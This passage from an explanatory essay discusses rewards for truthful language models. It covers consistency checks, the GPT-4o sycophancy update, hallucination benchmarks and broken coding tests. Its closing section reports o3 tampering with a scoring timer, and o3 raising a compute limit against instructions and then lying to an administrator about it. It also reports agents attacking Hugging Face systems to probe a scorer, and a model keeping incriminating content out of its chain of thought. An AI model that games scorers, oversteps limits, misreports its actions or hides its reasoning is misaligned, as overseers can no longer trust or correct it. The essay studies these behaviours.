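Training for support alone made the diagnoses better supported but hardly more accurate. This comparison is imperfect because the support-only version learned from fixed pairs of answers by different models instead of from rewards on its own answers. Rewarding correctness produced most of the gain in accuracy, and adding the reward for support then lowered F1 by 3 points.

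When Tamo and colleagues rescored the answers with a different evaluator, support still improved, but by less. They suggest the improvement was smaller because this evaluator lacked medical training. The model may also have learned some preferences specific to the evaluator that supplied its reward.

Tamo and colleagues warn that their reward doesn't check whether the evidence is correct. It can therefore give a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one, even though it includes an answer key. Suppose a record contains a mistake that points to the wrong diagnosis. An answer that follows the record can earn 2 points for grounding, 0 for correctness and 1 for format, for a total of 3. A correct diagnosis that the record fully contradicts earns 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2.

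This reward is based on a document rather than a majority vote, so it can teach a model to report facts it didn't already know, provided the document is right.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

Consistency can also be used to test a model's forecasts without an answer key or a wait for the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's forecasts on logically related questions, using ten rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, two wordings of the same question should get the same probability, and the probability that A and B both happen should equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

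They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the next poverty rate will be above 11% and a 45% chance that it will be 11% or below. If the model bought a $1 bet on each at those prices, a trader could sell it both for $1.15 and pay out exactly $1. In the version that Paleka and colleagues use, prices move as the trader bets, and the guaranteed profit is

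−2 · ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

where a and b are the two forecasts. Here it is about 0.024. The measure penalises errors near certainty more heavily. Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and score 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% miss 100% by the same amount and score 0.057.

For all the forecasters analysed, greater consistency correlated with more accurate forecasts, as measured by the Brier score. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, but other rules were nearly uninformative about accuracy, possibly because some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules, but it fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

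Consistency and accuracy may be correlated because more capable models are better at both, so increasing one won't necessarily increase the other. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting forecasts to remove the profit a trader could make from violations of chosen consistency rules. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and they did not become more accurate. The experiment changed the forecasts after the model had made them, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from training.

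### Whether consistency adds a constraint of its own

Consistency rules out some combinations of answers, which scoring each answer separately does not do. But it contains no information about which of the remaining combinations is true. That information has to come from what the model already knows or from outside evidence.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's responses and shows that maximising it pulls those responses towards what the pretrained model finds likely. Such training needs no labels, but it relies on what the model learned during pretraining. It should therefore help where the model's related beliefs are mostly true and do harm where they are mostly false.

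Suppose a model correctly answers that about 37 million of 325 million people were poor, but usually gives 13.2% when asked for the poverty rate. These answers are inconsistent, since 37 divided by 325 is about 11.4%. If the model assigns a high probability to the two counts and a lower one to the wrong rate, a reward for consistency can correct the rate to 11.4%, an answer the model rarely gave before. If the wrong rate has the higher probability, the easiest way to earn the same reward is to change the number of poor people to 43 million.

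## Evidence from deployed systems and industrial training

Deployed language models provide evidence that small experiments can't, because they are much larger and real users supply some of their rewards. Tracing a model's behaviour to any one reward is difficult, however, because the companies that release these models train them on many rewards at once and seldom publish how those rewards work.

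### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

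OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the model's memory of users and its data. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy down. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

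An invented example shows how small changes could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 0.6 higher on user feedback. If user feedback makes up 35% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.65 × 0.4 − 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.05 lower overall. At 45%, it scores 0.05 higher. With β at 0.05, the best policy's odds of flattering are about 0.4 times their starting value in the first case and about 2.7 times in the second. Flattery scores higher overall once user feedback exceeds 40% of the total, so several changes that are harmless one at a time could together make the flattering answer score higher.

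OpenAI's tests missed the problem for two reasons. First, none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the results for mathematics, coding and chat were generally good. Second, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but that trial measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to raise. Shoppers in the human study by Liang and colleagues were likewise satisfied with a misleading assistant until they learned what they had bought.

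Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called that decision wrong. This is a documented case of a developer releasing a worse model because its scores were good, which is one way benchmarks can affect models. At the time, OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It has since promised to treat both problems as reasons to block a launch.

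Users got more balanced answers after OpenAI restored the old version, so the update clearly caused the change. The evidence that the thumbs-up reward was responsible is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no training run that left out only this reward. It has also seen the memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The two accounts agree, but they come from the same company and rely on the same evidence. Laboratory studies of sycophancy make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it for this model.

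The episode is also only indirect evidence about truth. OpenAI describes a model that was too eager to please but gives no figures for factual accuracy before and after the update.

### False claims about people

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1, o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It released o3 and o4-mini with a system card, a report on the models' safety and limitations (OpenAI, 2025). The card gives results on PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people, and SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 short factual questions.

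Five months later, Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to compare o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI lists as its successor. As discussed earlier, ranking these two models by accuracy can favour the one that makes more errors.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA: o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA: o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
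| SimpleQA: o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA: o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA: o4-mini (April) | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| SimpleQA: o4-mini (September) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA: gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

For the April results, the last column is 100% minus the other two. This assumes that both rates are shares of all questions, which the card doesn't state but the SimpleQA figures suggest.

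On PersonQA, o3 gave false answers about twice as often as o1, although it also gave more right ones. If the last column is correct, o3 answered about 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. o3 ranks higher on accuracy, but o1 leads by 31 to 26 if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one.

OpenAI says that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, and that more research is needed to find the cause. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge.

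The pattern fits the argument that 0-1 grading rewards guessing, and it resembles the effect of the two-level reward in Wei and colleagues' experiments. But OpenAI doesn't publish the rewards it used for o3, or whether any of them graded facts about people. The models may also differ in size, pretraining text and the examples of good answers they imitated. A reward for guessing is therefore only one possible explanation, and the evidence for it is weaker than in the case of GPT-4o, where OpenAI itself named a reward.

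The successor to o4-mini changed in the opposite direction, declining 51 more questions per hundred. It gave 49 fewer wrong answers but only 2 fewer right ones. If o4-mini had declined that many more questions at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers, so the newer model can evidently recognise, to some extent, which questions it would get wrong. Its small loss of accuracy may not be real, since the two results for o4-mini differ by 4 points. A penalty for wrong answers could produce this behaviour, but so could supervised training on examples of declining. OpenAI doesn't report which of its changes caused it.

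### Hallucination rates in late 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the rates had briefly changed to 2% and 9.4% before returning to the original figures. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the set-up.

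Astra does better than Sol on either pair of figures, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because a 2-point variation is about half of Astra's rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowing more and how much from declining more often. Astra's 4.2% can't be compared with o3's 33% on PersonQA, because the tests are different.

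Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, published the benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) along with its scoring rules. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis explains that a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score, like the one Wei and colleagues use, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so refusing to answer does not lower it.

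When the benchmark came out in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best score was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Greater caution can't explain all of this rise. The highest share of right answers also rose, from 57% in April, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first, to 67% in September, and a model can't raise that share by declining to answer.

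In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience test, so scores on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are not comparable with the old ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the new version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Models did no better on the published questions than on the private ones, so there is little sign that they had memorised the test.

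The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which has an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% and its score was 54, so it must have got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

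Carbon is ahead under the benchmark's one-point penalty for a wrong answer, but Fable would be ahead if the penalty were less than about half a point. By the threshold rule, the two would be about equally useful to someone who wants an answer whenever it has at least a 35% chance of being right.

A low hallucination rate is weak evidence of knowledge. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Its name suggests about a billion parameters, and a model that small can't store many facts, so it presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer. In the later version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it was not in the top three on the main score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

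### Why released models don't isolate a reward

Astra improved on Sol in many respects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes meant to improve the model's alignment, from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have lowered its hallucination rate. Better pretraining data could give the model more facts, supervised examples could teach it to decline, and a different reward could change how sure it has to be before it answers.

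Even separate counts of right, wrong and missing answers can't show what caused them. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, for example, someone who saw only the finished models might have blamed the rewards for habits that came from supervised training.

A clean test of the reward's effect would be to train the same starting model twice and change only the reward, as Wei and colleagues did with small models. Developers could run this test on large models, but none of the results described here comes from one. Developers also use test results to choose which version of a model to release, so a released model reflects that choice as well as its training.

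### Tests that reject correct programs

Automatic checks look most reliable in programming, and OpenAI has examined two widely used sets of them. SWE-bench turns real repairs to open-source Python projects into problems. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code. Its solution passes if it satisfies the tests written for the original repair and doesn't break anything that worked before. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

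That review missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that at least 59.4% had flaws that cause correct solutions to fail:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require details that the description never mentions. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
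- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for extra features. One repair had fixed three faults, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.
- **Other flaws** account for the remaining 5.1%.

OpenAI chose to audit these problems because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole set. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the 500, and the share is higher if any of the unaudited problems are also flawed.

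SWE-bench is an evaluation, but developers also use tests as training rewards, as with DeepSeek-R1. Suppose a policy in training makes 16 attempts at the first problem above. All 16 are correct repairs, but only one happens to give its function the name used in the hidden tests, `get_annotation`. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. Training would make 15 correct repairs less likely and teach the policy to guess names in tests it can't see.

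A model may also know from its pretraining text a parameter name that the tests require but the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one of them, the model recalled such a parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. Training a model to solve these problems would partly reward it for remembering the original repair.

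OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, and then retracted the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher who made the final decision judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The other 445 tasks didn't get this closer review, so some broken tasks may remain uncounted.

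In this audit, many tests were again too strict, but some checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI reviewers did so in 4.1%.

The pass rates suggest that broken tasks also contribute to high scores. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 72.6%, so the best models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the set. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum is 14.4%. Some of those solutions may be correct, since a correct repair can satisfy an overly strict test by chance. Others may be incomplete, or may meet unstated requirements that the model remembered or guessed.

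The audits show that ordinary test suites contain many errors, even after expert review, but not what those errors do to a model in training. OpenAI counted broken tasks but didn't measure how often wrong programs pass or correct ones fail, so we can't use its figures to calculate how much information the reward would carry. In Zhang's experiment, weak tests did little harm to small models. But a policy can learn to exploit an error that depends on a particular name, and training sets with many thousands of tasks probably get less expert review than a well-known benchmark.

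### Models that work on the scorer

A model can interfere with the program that scores a task instead of solving the task. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested o3 before its release and found that it tried reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts. OpenAI summarises the results in the system card. On a task to make a calculation run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time.

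The same card describes a case more directly about truth. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a job that needed more computing credits than the model's limit allowed and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit from 100 to 500 credits. When an administrator asked about this, it said it had stayed within the original limit and invented another explanation. Apollo's tests strongly push a model towards a goal, so they show that o3 could lie in this way but not how often it does in normal use.

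A much larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive appears to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal its answers.

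The incident happened during an evaluation, not training, so rewards given during it can't have taught the agents to behave this way. Earlier training may have, since rewarding a policy whenever the scorer accepts its work can reinforce attempts to learn about the scorer. Experiments show that learned cheating can spread to other tasks. But METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, so whether training contributed is still unknown. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

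OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. These are the company's own figures, and Astra differs from Sol in too many ways to attribute the lower rate to a change in its rewards.

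In a later revision of Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that finding no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings, and it lists the model's awareness of being tested among the limitations. The card also reports that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Investigators who rely on the chain of thought to work out why a model attacked a scorer may therefore learn less from newer models.
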